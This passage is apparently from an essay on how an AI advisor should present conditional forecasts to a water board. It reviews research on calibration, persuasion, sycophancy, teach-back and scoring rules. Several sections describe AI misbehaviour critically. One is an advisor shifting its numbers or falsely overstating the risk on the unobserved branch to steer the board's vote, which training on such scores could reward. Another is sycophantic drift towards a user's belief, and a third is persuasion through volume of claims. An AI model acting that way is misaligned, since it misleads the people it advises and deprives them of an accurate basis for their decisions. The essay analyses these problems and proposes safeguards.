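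*Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) gives another reason for bias by showing that a biased forecast can be optimal when policymakers react to it, their reaction changes the outcome, and the forecaster doesn't know how they will react. This reason matters less for a conditional forecast, because each branch specifies what the policymakers do.

The main objection to shifting the number is that it is dishonest. If the advisor expects emergencies in 25 of 100 such summers but says 19%, the board will believe the wrong number. The weights in prospect theory describe choices rather than beliefs, so a member who hears "25%" may believe it and still give the risk extra weight out of caution. Telling this member 19% would override that preference by misleading them about the risk.

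The false number also misleads anyone who calculates with it. A careful board would conclude from the shifted figures that restrictions lower the risk by 10.2 points. If the restrictions cost $10 million, the board would impose them when it shouldn't. The problem is worse for extreme probabilities, since the study's approximate formula turns 90% into 99.8% and 95% into slightly more than 100%.

In some settings the shift even goes in the wrong direction. Students in the salting game salted too seldom when the forecast was around 20%, so the advisor would have had to raise that number to get them to salt, but the formula lowers it to 13%.

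Readers may also learn to undo the shift. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people used only an AI's stated confidence to judge whether its answers were right. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten of 50 rounds to 87% in the last ten, because they learned to discount its numbers. But they got feedback after every round, whereas a water board sees one outcome a year and would probably never notice the shift. The shift would then keep working, but nobody could correct it if it was wrong. Suspicion can also make people respond less to forecasts, as customers do in the theoretical model in *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) when a platform loses little by misstating its forecasts.

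Someone who favours shifting the probability must assume that the advisor knows how each reader weighs probabilities, that those weights are mistakes the reader would want corrected, and that nobody will do arithmetic with the number or pass it on. Someone who opposes shifting must assume either that people can choose well enough from the true number or that honesty is worth some worse choices. The first of these two assumptions is easier to defend, because the advisor can add a recommendation. In the token game, people given the true probability and open advice chose the better option in 82% to 91% of the rounds where they should have left the default. An advisor that wants to change the board's vote should argue for the change openly and report the 25% unchanged.

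### Writing the advice

Before recommending anything, the advisor should ask the board how bad it considers an emergency compared with a summer of restrictions. If the board won't say, or its members disagree, the advisor can remind them that the break-even point is an emergency 10.5 times as bad as the restrictions, and each member can apply their own values.

If the board does supply its costs, the forecast should come first, so that a member who rejects the recommendation can still use the probabilities. Since an AI can also sway people through conversation, the board should be able to check the recommendation with a calculator and no further help from the advisor:

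> The forecast chance of an emergency shortage this summer is 15.5% if the board restricts water use from 1 May to 30 September, and 25% if it imposes no restrictions in that period. The board puts the cost of an emergency at $100 million and the cost of a summer of restrictions at $6 million. The advisor has not changed these figures. On these values, the advisor recommends restricting water use, because the expected cost is $21.5 million with restrictions and $25 million without. The recommendation would change if the board put the cost of restrictions above $9.5 million, or if restrictions lowered the chance of an emergency by less than 6 percentage points. An emergency is unlikely either way, so a summer without one would not show that the restrictions were a mistake.

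## How an AI's explanations and conversation change what people believe

A board member who reads the recommendation will probably ask for the reasons, and an AI advisor can answer at any length. The answer can change what the member believes about the risk even if the forecast stays the same. If the advisor gives a 25% chance of a shortage and then writes three paragraphs about low reservoirs and a dry spring, the member may come away thinking the chance is about 50%.

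### Longer explanations and unearned confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested what people infer from an AI's prose when they can't see how confident the model is. In the study, 301 people in the United States read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to its own answer.

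With the models' ordinary explanations, people generally overestimated how often the exam answers were right. They were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have rated the right answer higher only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own probabilities would have been higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so the models had useful information that their explanations didn't convey.

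The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest were statements like "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting the right answers. Their success rate on the same measure was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation.

People's estimates became more accurate when Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model's tone matched its confidence. The models are old and the questions had known answers, so the results may not carry over exactly to forecasts. An advisor that states a probability also depends less on tone.

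Still, the advisor should probably answer "Why 25%?" in two or three sentences at first, and give more detail on request. It should also say that the 25% already takes these reasons into account. Otherwise a member who hears that the reservoirs are low may raise their estimate above 25%, counting the same evidence twice.

### How far advice moves people

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measured how people respond to AI advice that gives no number or reasons. (DGP means data-generating process, here the unknown method behind the advice.) They showed 377 people 160 photographs each and asked for the probability that the person pictured was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then announced "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of before-and-after beliefs.

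People who were already nearly certain changed their estimates a lot when the AI contradicted them, but hardly at all when it agreed. Those who started at 10% or less raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 31.8% after hearing "over 21", while those who started between 40% and 50% went up by only about 8 percentage points.

Bayes' rule gives nearly the opposite pattern. The AI classified about 83% of the people who were over 21 as "over 21", along with 30% of those who weren't, so that answer should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by 0.83/0.30, or about 2.8. This raises a belief of 2.5% to about 7%, and a belief of 45% to about 69%. The calculation assumes that the starting beliefs were well calibrated and that the AI's errors were independent of the participants' own. Many of the extreme beliefs were surely overconfident, so some of the large changes may have been reasonable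 corrections.

Kovach and colleagues told half the participants how accurate the AI was, but this barely changed how they revised their beliefs. Before the advice, people were on the right side of 50% in 61.8% of cases, and afterwards in 66.2%. The AI alone was right in 76.3%, and 91% of participants would have done better by copying it. An AI that outputs only "restrict" would give the water board the same kind of advice, which indicates which way to move but not how far.

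When the advice is a number, people tend to move part of the way towards it. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people play city managers in a university course assignment. The players forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a city grant, saw a recommended figure, and then gave a final forecast. A player who starts at 100, sees 200 and finishes at 165 gives the advice a weight of 0.65.

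Players gave an average weight of 0.65 to advice labelled as coming from the city's AI system, 0.55 to advice labelled as coming from a personal AI assistant and 0.55 to advice labelled as coming from a human expert. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance and only labelled them as AI or expert advice. The margins of error overlap heavily, and a second way of calculating the weights reverses the order, giving 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people trust AI forecasts more or less than human ones. When players saw both AI recommendations, they gave about a third of the weight to their own first guess.

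Suppose a water board member initially puts the chance of a shortage without restrictions at 5%, and gives the advisor's forecast of 25% a weight of 0.6. The member's new estimate is 17%. The member may have read the 25% correctly and disagreed with it. Clearer wording won't settle that disagreement, though it can correct a misreading.

Members may also ask their own chatbots for a second opinion. Liu and Sinchaisri work out how an advisor that expects this could shift its recommendation in the opposite direction to cancel the chatbot's influence. In their game, a simple version reduced the average error from 30.3 to 24.9, but the difference could be due to chance. That version also required the researchers to know the right answer, which a real advisor doesn't know, and shifting a recommendation this way is as dishonest as shifting any other forecast.

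### The judgment that readers start with

If people keep a third or more of the weight on their own judgment, the final belief depends heavily on how good that judgment is. In Friedman's study, 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners judged probabilities poorly. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

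The two-minute training was a short explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Officials who read it scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't, and 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. This is a good return on two minutes, but 0.274 is still worse than 0.25. The surveys captured quick intuitions, mostly about current facts, so considered decisions may be better. (On the questions about the future, the officials were more overconfident still.)

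Friedman also found that people give a higher probability to whichever possibility the question names. He asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. An advisor asking a board member for their own estimate should therefore mention both a shortage and a summer without one in its question.

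AI help can make forecasts more accurate even when readers are imperfect. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant to consult. One group's assistant followed the methods of superforecasters. A second group's assistant was designed to be overconfident and to neglect how often such events usually happen. A control group had a weaker model that made no numerical predictions. The first two groups were both 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group.

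The similar results for the good and bad assistants depend partly on one unusual question. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. The study used only six questions, and Schoenegger and colleagues call for more research on how robust the pattern is.

Few studies have followed up on the experiment directly. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the experiment didn't isolate why the assistants helped, and the other study of people forecasting with AI that it mentions alongside the experiment is a preliminary pilot. Perhaps even a bad assistant helps by raising considerations that people would have missed. AI forecasters are now roughly as accurate as professionals, so a reader who adjusts an AI's number by instinct is more likely than before to make it worse.

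If all the board members consult the same advisor, they may make the same mistake. Averaging several people's judgments works best when their errors differ. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that a single authoritative AI that many people consult privately is a new kind of social influence on forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues checked whether their assistants made people's forecasts too alike and found no consistent sign of it, but a board should still be wary of treating nine similar opinions as independent.

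### An advisor that argues too well

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person who was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI.

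The AI systems' advantage seems to come from saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it persuaded people no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

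People were also nearly unable to notice false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had "lied or made things up". Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend on the people who build and deploy the AI.

These systems had instructions to persuade, and they argued about policies instead of probabilities. An advisor without such instructions would presumably sway people less. But chatbots often give long answers full of facts to ordinary questions too, and such answers from the advisor could easily change a member's vote even if its forecast stayed at 25% throughout.

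When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline doesn't help a board that votes the same week. Limiting the length of the advisor's replies is a more useful safeguard, and the experiment with human-length messages gives some reason to think it would work.

### An advisor that agrees too readily

Language models also tend to adjust their answers to suit the user, which is called sycophancy. In a forecast, this can change the number itself. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked six models for conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a negotiation would end a certain way given some new fact. They then repeated the questions with an added sentence saying that the user, or someone else, believed the outcome would occur.

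All six models shifted their probabilities towards the user's belief. The researchers measured the shift in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If each model's average shift is applied to the authority's 25% probability, a member who says "I think there will be a shortage" would raise it to about 28% with Claude Haiku 4.5, 33% with GPT-4o mini and 52% with a very small Llama model. These are small or old models, and larger ones may do better. Training the Llama model to keep its probabilities consistent with each other reduced its shift by 33% to 40%.

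Some movement may be reasonable, because an opinion can be evidence. Most of GPT-4o mini's shift also occurred when the opinion belonged to someone other than the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines factual sycophancy as moving further towards a user's belief than its value as evidence justifies. Removing this sycophancy without making models ignore useful information is still an unsolved problem. The forecast should change if a member says that the main pump is out until August, but it shouldn't change much if the member just says that everything will be fine.

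An AI's agreement also affects the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total, in which some participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those whose AI took their side became surer that they had been right, and less willing to repair the relationship, than those whose AI didn't.

That experiment compared two kinds of AI, while *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) also included people who had no AI, and its result is more encouraging. About 1,500 Americans said which way they were leaning on tasks that included forecasting, updating beliefs and dividing money. They then either decided alone or first chatted with an AI for about three minutes. The AI did favour the user's side, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting their leaning.

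Even so, the chats brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chats would drive such people further apart. The chats also slightly improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations. A more sycophantic version of the AI brought people together less but didn't push them apart.

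This is probably because people learned from the AI and discounted its flattery. Choices converged more when the AI stated more facts and raised more opposing arguments. A mildly agreeable advisor might therefore do a divided water board more good than harm. It should still give the best argument against a member's view and keep its probability unchanged until someone offers new evidence.

### Asking readers to say it back

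Unlike a printed forecast, a conversation also lets the advisor check what the reader has understood. Doctors do this with a technique called teach-back, described in *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*. The doctor explains something, asks the patient to repeat it, corrects any mistakes and asks again, as often as necessary. The doctor begins by saying that the aim is to make sure the explanation was clear, so that the patient doesn't feel tested.

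Without such a check, people tend to assume their explanations have been understood. *Teach-back*, a systematic review, cites a study in which 77% of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57% of patients could recall it correctly.

The three things that conversation makes possible have had very different amounts of testing:

- **Restating.** In a proof-of-concept study, *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, patients understood the risks and benefits of surgery better when surgeons used teach-back, and the visits didn't become much longer. The study itself calls for larger trials.
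- **Answering follow-up questions.** *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, another review, describes a randomized trial on coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Patients who put their questions to GPT-3 understood the risks significantly better than patients who went through the usual consent process with a physician.
- **Correcting a named error.** This is one step of teach-back, so the surgical study can't show how much it contributes by itself.

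None of these studies had an AI ask someone to restate a conditional forecast, but AI can write questions that test comprehension. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* reports that GPT-4 wrote multiple-choice comprehension questions from cancer trial consent forms, and that these agreed with human annotations more than 85% of the time. The model made mistakes when it went beyond the text of the forms, so an advisor that answers follow-up questions should stay close to the forecast it has already made.

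For the water authority, the check would take a minute or two. Suppose the advisor has given a board member the two probabilities of an emergency, 15.5% with restrictions and 25% without. It adds, "I want to be sure I explained that clearly. Could you tell me in your own words what the forecast says about each option?" The member replies that there is a 25% chance of an emergency and that restrictions lower it by 15.5 points, to 9.5%.

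The member remembers both numbers but has mistaken the remaining risk for the reduction in risk. At the board's figure of $100 million per emergency, this mistake makes restrictions look worth $15.5 million instead of $9.5 million, so the member would support them even at a cost of $12 million, which is more than they are worth. If the advisor had asked "Is that clear?", the member would probably have said yes.

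The advisor should name the mistake instead of repeating the whole forecast. "The 15.5% is the chance of an emergency if the board restricts water use," it writes. "Restrictions lower the chance by 9.5 percentage points. Out of 200 summers like this one, about 50 would have an emergency without restrictions and about 31 with them. What is the chance of an emergency if the board votes for restrictions?" This time the member answers 15.5%.

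The member then objects that 25% seems far too high, citing twenty years on the board. The advisor keeps its estimate and asks whether the member knows of anything the estimate leaves out. The member mentions a new pipeline from the next county that opens in June, which the advisor hadn't known about. Since the pipeline could lower the risk under both options, the advisor says it will redo both forecasts instead of offering a lower number on the spot. If the member had mentioned only the twenty years, the advisor should have kept the 25%, and the member would have been free to disagree.

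## Measuring whether people have understood

Anyone who tests a message has to decide what counts as understanding, because two reasonable tests can give different results for the same reader. A board member who can repeat the 15.5% an advisor gave them a minute ago may still not believe it, or may ignore it when they vote.

### Recall, belief, decision and trust

Researchers mostly ask people what the message said (recall), what they themselves think the probability is (belief), what they would do (decision), or how much they trust the source (trust). Suppose four members of the water board have read the forecast of 15.5% with restrictions and 25% without. They all accept the board's figures of $100 million for an emergency and $6 million for a summer of restrictions.

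| Member | Recalls (with; without) | Believes (with; without) | Vote | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15.5%; 25% | 3%; 5% | Against restrictions | 3 |
| B | Neither number | 20%; 30% | For restrictions | 2 |
| C | 15.5%; 25% | 15.5%; 25% | Against restrictions | 4 |
| D | 32%; 14% | 32%; 14% | Against restrictions | 5 |

Member A read the forecast correctly but doesn't believe it. Member B has forgotten both numbers and doubts the advisor, but has a good enough idea of the effect to vote for the cheaper option. Member C believes the forecast exactly as stated, but votes against restrictions because an emergency is unlikely either way. Member D trusts the advisor completely but has confused its forecast with the historical record. A recall test would pass A and C, and a trust survey would favour C and D, so neither would identify B, the only member who votes well.

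In a real experiment too, people's decisions were better than their stated beliefs. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed a fantasy sports game in which people saw charts of a team's likely scores with and without a new player. They decided whether to pay for the player, and estimated the probability that the team would score higher with the player than without. Their decisions earned nearly as much as was possible with the information in the charts. Their probability estimates were much worse, and acting on them would have earned less.

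When Wu and colleagues corrected the consistent errors in these estimates, much of the gap closed. People had taken in information that they couldn't express as a probability. This may have been partly because the question was about whether the team would score more than it had before, while the right choice depended on its chance of winning. A test of the water forecast should therefore ask for the chance of an emergency under each option, because the vote depends on those two numbers.

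Trust is the least useful of these measures. When Nizri and colleagues deliberately shifted the probabilities they showed people, reported trust stayed about the same, so a trust survey wouldn't have revealed that the numbers were false. Researchers also disagree about how to define good trust. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) notes that some studies of AI advice define it as agreeing with the AI when it is right, while others define it as rating the AI higher when it is right.

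### Calibration through the reader

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as calibrated if its reader can make calibrated forecasts from it. It therefore tests the reader's forecasts, whereas a calibration test normally checks the numbers a forecaster states. Because the result depends on the reader, the same paragraph can be calibrated for engineers and badly calibrated for residents.

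Band and colleagues used this definition to train a model. They had Llama 2 7B, a small open model, write many paragraphs in response to the same request. Another model merged these drafts into one paragraph, stating confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. They then trained Llama to write such paragraphs directly.

The next step was reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The model wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to give probabilities for the possible answers to a related question. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. Like the Brier score, this is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities.

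People made much better calibrated forecasts, with no loss of accuracy, after reading the trained model's paragraphs about trivia questions than after reading paragraphs from models trained only to be factually accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science questions and biographies, which the training hadn't covered. The trained model was about as well calibrated as versions of GPT-4, although it had far less factual knowledge. But Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, which a board member with twenty years' experience won't do.

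Yeh and colleagues later called this sort of calibration necessary but not sufficient, because two texts can be equally well calibrated on average while readers agree about one and disagree about the other. Their measure gives the worst score to a text that leaves readers firmly agreeing on something false.

*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) examines how much calibration a decision maker needs. If forecasts are fully calibrated, no way of using them beats acting as if they were true. But when there are many possible outcomes, achieving full calibration takes an impractical amount of data. The paper proves that a weaker condition is enough to make acting on the forecasts the best policy for a decision maker who plans for the worst case that the condition allows. Roughly, the forecasts that lead to each choice must be right on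 average. For the water board, this would mean checking the forecasts that lead it to restrict separately from the forecasts that don't.

### What a communication error costs

Suppose the advisor's probability q is right and the reader believes r. The emergency happens with probability q, which gives the reader a Brier score of (1 − r)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − q, which gives r². The reader's expected score is therefore:

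q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term is the unavoidable uncertainty, which the advisor faces as well. The cost of the communication error is (r − q)². An error of 20 points thus costs four times as much as an error of 10. (If the advisor is wrong, a reader who misunderstands it may score better by luck.)

Member D believes the probability is 32% with restrictions, an error of 16.5 points that adds 0.165² = 0.027 to the expected score. Without restrictions, D believes it is 14%, an error of 11 points that adds 0.012. Both additions look small on a scale where answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

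D's estimate of the difference between the branches is much further off. D thinks restrictions raise the risk by 18 points, when they lower it by 9.5. The errors on the two branches have opposite signs, so they add up to 27.5 points in the difference. Applying the same squared-error rule to the difference gives 0.275² = 0.076. If D had overestimated both risks by the same amount, the errors would have cancelled out.

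Regret measures the extra expected cost of the resulting vote compared with the better option. By D's numbers, the expected cost is $38 million with restrictions and $14 million without, so D votes against them. By the advisor's numbers, restricting is $3.5 million cheaper, so D's regret is $3.5 million.

The table compares D with two other readers:

| Reader | Believes (with; without) | Brier cost (with; without) | Error in the difference | Regret |
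|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, who uses the historical record | 32%; 14% | 0.027; 0.012 | 27.5 points | $3.5 million |
| E, who exaggerates both risks | 30%; 39.5% | 0.021; 0.021 | 0 points | $0 |
| F, who gives the average for both | 20.25%; 20.25% | 0.002; 0.002 | 9.5 points | $3.5 million |

Reader F has by far the best Brier scores and is also calibrated. If restrictions were randomly assigned to half of all summers, 20.25% of all summers would bring an emergency, as F says. But F believes that restrictions do nothing and votes against them, which causes the same loss as D's much larger mistake. Reader E badly exaggerates both risks but votes correctly. Band and colleagues saw the same danger in their own measure, since a model that always stated its average accuracy would get a perfect calibration score, so they checked that their model used a wide range of confidence levels.

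A test of whether readers understood a conditional forecast should report their error on each branch and their error on the difference between the branches. Regret, the loss from choosing a worse option because of a misunderstanding, can't replace these two measures, because it depends on the board's costs and is zero for any mistake that doesn't change the vote. If restrictions cost $1 million, for example, a reader could believe they lower the risk by 2 percentage points, or by 40, and have zero regret either way.

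### The branch that nobody sees

All of this assumes that the advisor's probabilities are right, which is hard to check. If the board restricts water use, what happens that summer can be evidence for or against the 15.5%, but nobody learns what would have happened without restrictions. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, distinguish being right about the option taken, which is all the data can test, from being right about the options not taken.

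Conditional forecasts have an advantage over ordinary forecasts, which can defeat themselves, as when a warning of rising infections leads to measures that prevent them. Sometimes any number the forecaster announced would turn out wrong. Giving a separate forecast for each possible decision avoids this problem, provided that the forecasts affect the outcome only through the decision. The water forecast would not meet this condition if residents read it in the newspaper and started filling their bathtubs before the board voted.

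Scoring can reward the advisor for a false forecast, because the forecast influences which branch happens. Suppose restrictions cost $12 million instead of $6 million. They would still prevent only $9.5 million in expected damage, so an honest forecast leads the board to leave water unrestricted. The advisor's expected Brier score is then 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. If the advisor instead claims that the risk without restrictions is 40%, the board restricts water. The advisor is then scored on its honest forecast of a 15.5% risk with restrictions, and its expected score improves to 0.155 × 0.845, or about 0.13. Nobody can test the 40% claim, because the unrestricted branch never happens, and the board is $2.5 million worse off on average.

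It is easier to predict whether an emergency will happen with restrictions, because the probability of 15.5% is further from 50% than the probability without them. An advisor can therefore expect a better score if it steers the board towards restrictions. A developer who trains a model on such scores could unintentionally teach it to steer decisions in this way.

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified the problem in 2010. They proved that no scoring rule that treats the options alike can guarantee honesty if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. Boeken and colleagues extend the result to cases where forecasts influence events in other ways. They show that ordinary scoring rules can reward a forecaster for being wrong even about the option the decision maker takes, if every accurate forecast would lead to an option whose outcome is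 harder to predict.

Markets have the same weakness. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays experts for improving its forecast of whichever option the company chooses. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast didn't change. If the expert falsely says that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

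### Ways to reward honesty

Chen and colleagues prove that forecasters do best by being honest about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecast, though rare exceptions are possible with a single expert. The decision maker must also divide each score by the probability of choosing the option that was taken, so that unlikely options count for more. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question only if any of them might be marked and the unlikely ones carry extra weight.

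A water board could choose at random, following the forecast 95% of the time and taking the other option 5% of the time. If the other option is $3.5 million worse, this would cost $175,000 per summer on average. It would also multiply the advisor's score by 20 whenever the board took the worse option, so the score would be uninformative until the board had made many decisions. And a board that has just read that restrictions would save $3.5 million may refuse to forgo them because of a die roll.

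In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) avoid choosing inferior options by scoring forecasts of an observable proxy for the outcomes. For example, the authority will know the summer's rainfall however it votes, so it can always score the advisor's rainfall forecast. That score would test the advisor's view of the weather but not its view of the effects of restrictions.

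Another approach is to pay for good decisions. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* considers an expert who recommends an option and predicts its outcome. If the expert's reward is the decision maker's result, such as the authority's savings, the expert never gains by steering towards the worse option. But this reward doesn't require accurate forecasts. An advisor that said 5% and 50% would lead the board to the same vote, and earn the same reward, as one that said 15.5% and 25%. Boeken and colleagues fix this for the option taken by adding an accuracy bonus smaller than the gap between the two options, $3.5 million in this case, but the forecast for the other option can still be wrong.

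Experts may also care which option is chosen. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes compensating them for decisions they dislike. This seems more relevant to a consultant who also sells desalination plants than to an AI, though an AI's developer could have a stake in the decision.

Competition is more promising for AI advisors, because running two costs little. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes scoring each forecaster on how much it beats the others. An option whose outcome is easy to predict helps every forecaster equally, so none gains by steering the decision maker towards it, and in equilibrium the decision maker takes the best option. However, two advisors built on the same model might share a blind spot, which competition between them wouldn't expose.

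The advisor may also leave out an outcome that matters. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) extends joint scoring to choosing which outcomes to report. An advisor can safely combine two outcomes if separating them wouldn't change the choice, but combining a minor failure with a major one might change it. The decision maker takes only one option, so they can't find out afterwards whether they missed something important about the others.

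To check the probabilities themselves, the authority has three main methods:

| Method | What it shows | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated worlds | Both branches of the same case | Building the simulator | Skill in a simulation may not carry over to real reservoirs |
| Random choices | The real average effect of each option | Sometimes taking the worse option | Few boards would accept it for a major decision |
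| Many small decisions | How often each forecast comes true | Collecting enough cases | Without randomization, restricted cases may be drier |

The other two methods need many real cases, unlike simulations such as ForecastBench-Sim. A study needs about 280 summers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 15.5% and 25% at the usual 5% significance level. One authority would take more than five centuries to collect this data. Using 560 districts in a single summer wouldn't solve the problem, because droughts affect neighbouring districts together.

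Repeated decisions help with the steering problem. Boeken and colleagues show how to use several outcomes to estimate how hard each branch was to predict, and subtract that estimate from the score so that the advisor gains nothing from an easy branch. The method needs at least two observations of each option that comes up. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) applies the alternative, weighting by the probability of each choice, to simulated series of decisions in which forecasters learn from their scores.

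The sensible plan is for the authority to test the advisor first in simulations and then by randomizing minor measures, such as the timing of leaflets or small changes in water pressure. Passing these tests wouldn't prove the advisor's forecast for a full summer of restrictions, but an advisor that fails them shouldn't be giving such a forecast.

Testing the reader's understanding is much easier than testing the forecast. The correct answers for both branches are what the advisor said, so a researcher can measure the communication error right away. A developer could also adapt the training method of Band and colleagues by rewarding text that brings the reader's probabilities close to the advisor's. This would avoid the problem that one branch's outcome is never observed, but the text would pass on the advisor's mistakes along with its knowledge.

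### A complete experiment

Many experiments on AI advice don't give participants enough information to work out the right answer, so they can't show whether people's decisions are flawed. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies and found that 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 had given participants enough information. If researchers don't tell participants how often the event happens or how mistakes will be scored, participants have to guess, and their guesses may look like bias.

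They also insist that a choice be judged by what the person could have known. Someone who carries an umbrella on a 70% forecast of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. The experiment below follows their advice and uses the water example, but nobody has run it.

Each participant acts as the board of 12 fictional water authorities. An emergency costs $100 million and restrictions cost $6 million. Restrictions lower the risk of an emergency by 9.5 percentage points in six of the authorities, where they are worth imposing, and by 2.5 points in the other six, where they are not, so every wrong vote has a regret of $3.5 million. The risk without restrictions takes the same six values in both groups (15%, 25%, 35%, 45%, 55% and 65%), so participants can't tell from that risk alone how to vote. They also see a historical record for each authority, in which summers with restrictions had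 more emergencies than summers without them.

The instructions explain the costs and work through an expected-cost example with different numbers. They also say that the advisor's probabilities are correct and already take the record into account. A perfectly rational participant would then get every vote right, whichever message they saw.

The study needs about 900 adults who have served on a council, school board or similar body. A computer assigns 300 of them at random to each of three groups:

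- **Bare numbers.** The message gives the two percentages, labelled "with restrictions" and "without restrictions".
- **Full statement.** The message also names who acts and when, explains what the percentages count, and says that they estimate the effect of the vote and why they differ from the record.
- **Full statement with a check.** For the first two authorities, an AI also asks participants to restate the forecast, corrects any specific mistake and asks again. The full-statement group spends the same time rereading the message.

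Participants vote first, then give their own probability of an emergency under each option. The message stays on the screen, as it would stay on a board member's desk. After the last authority, the message disappears, and participants report what the advisor said and rate how much they trust the advisor. They get no feedback during the task, because it would teach them the answers and make differences between messages harder to detect.

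Before collecting any data, the researchers should simulate readers who make known mistakes. Wu and colleagues recommend comparing two imaginary people, one who uses the information perfectly and one who knows how the cases are distributed but never sees the message. The gap between their results is the value of the information. Here, someone who always casts the same vote has an average regret of $1.75 million per authority, so that is the value a message can add. The table gives the share of it that each simulated reader would capture:

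| Simulated reader | Correct votes out of 12 | Share of the value captured |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the forecast correctly | 12 | 100% |
| Rounds both percentages to the nearest 5 | 12 | 100% |
| Restricts if the risk without restrictions is above 40% | 6 | 0% |
| Relies on the historical record | 6 | 0% |
| Mistakes the remaining risk for the reduction | 5 | −17% |

The design detects errors that matter without counting harmless rounding. The last reader makes the same mistake that teach-back revealed in the board member, and would do better without the message.

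Comparing performance with this baseline keeps results from looking better than they are. An experiment on bus arrival times reported that, with one chart, half of people's decisions earned at least 95% of the best possible payoff. Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who never looked at a chart could earn 90% to 96% of it, depending on the scenario, by always leaving at the same well-chosen time. In the water experiment, a person who ignores the forecasts has an average total cost of $40 million, less than 5% above the best possible $38.25 million, so someone who comes within 5% of optimal may have done no better than if they had ignored the forecasts.

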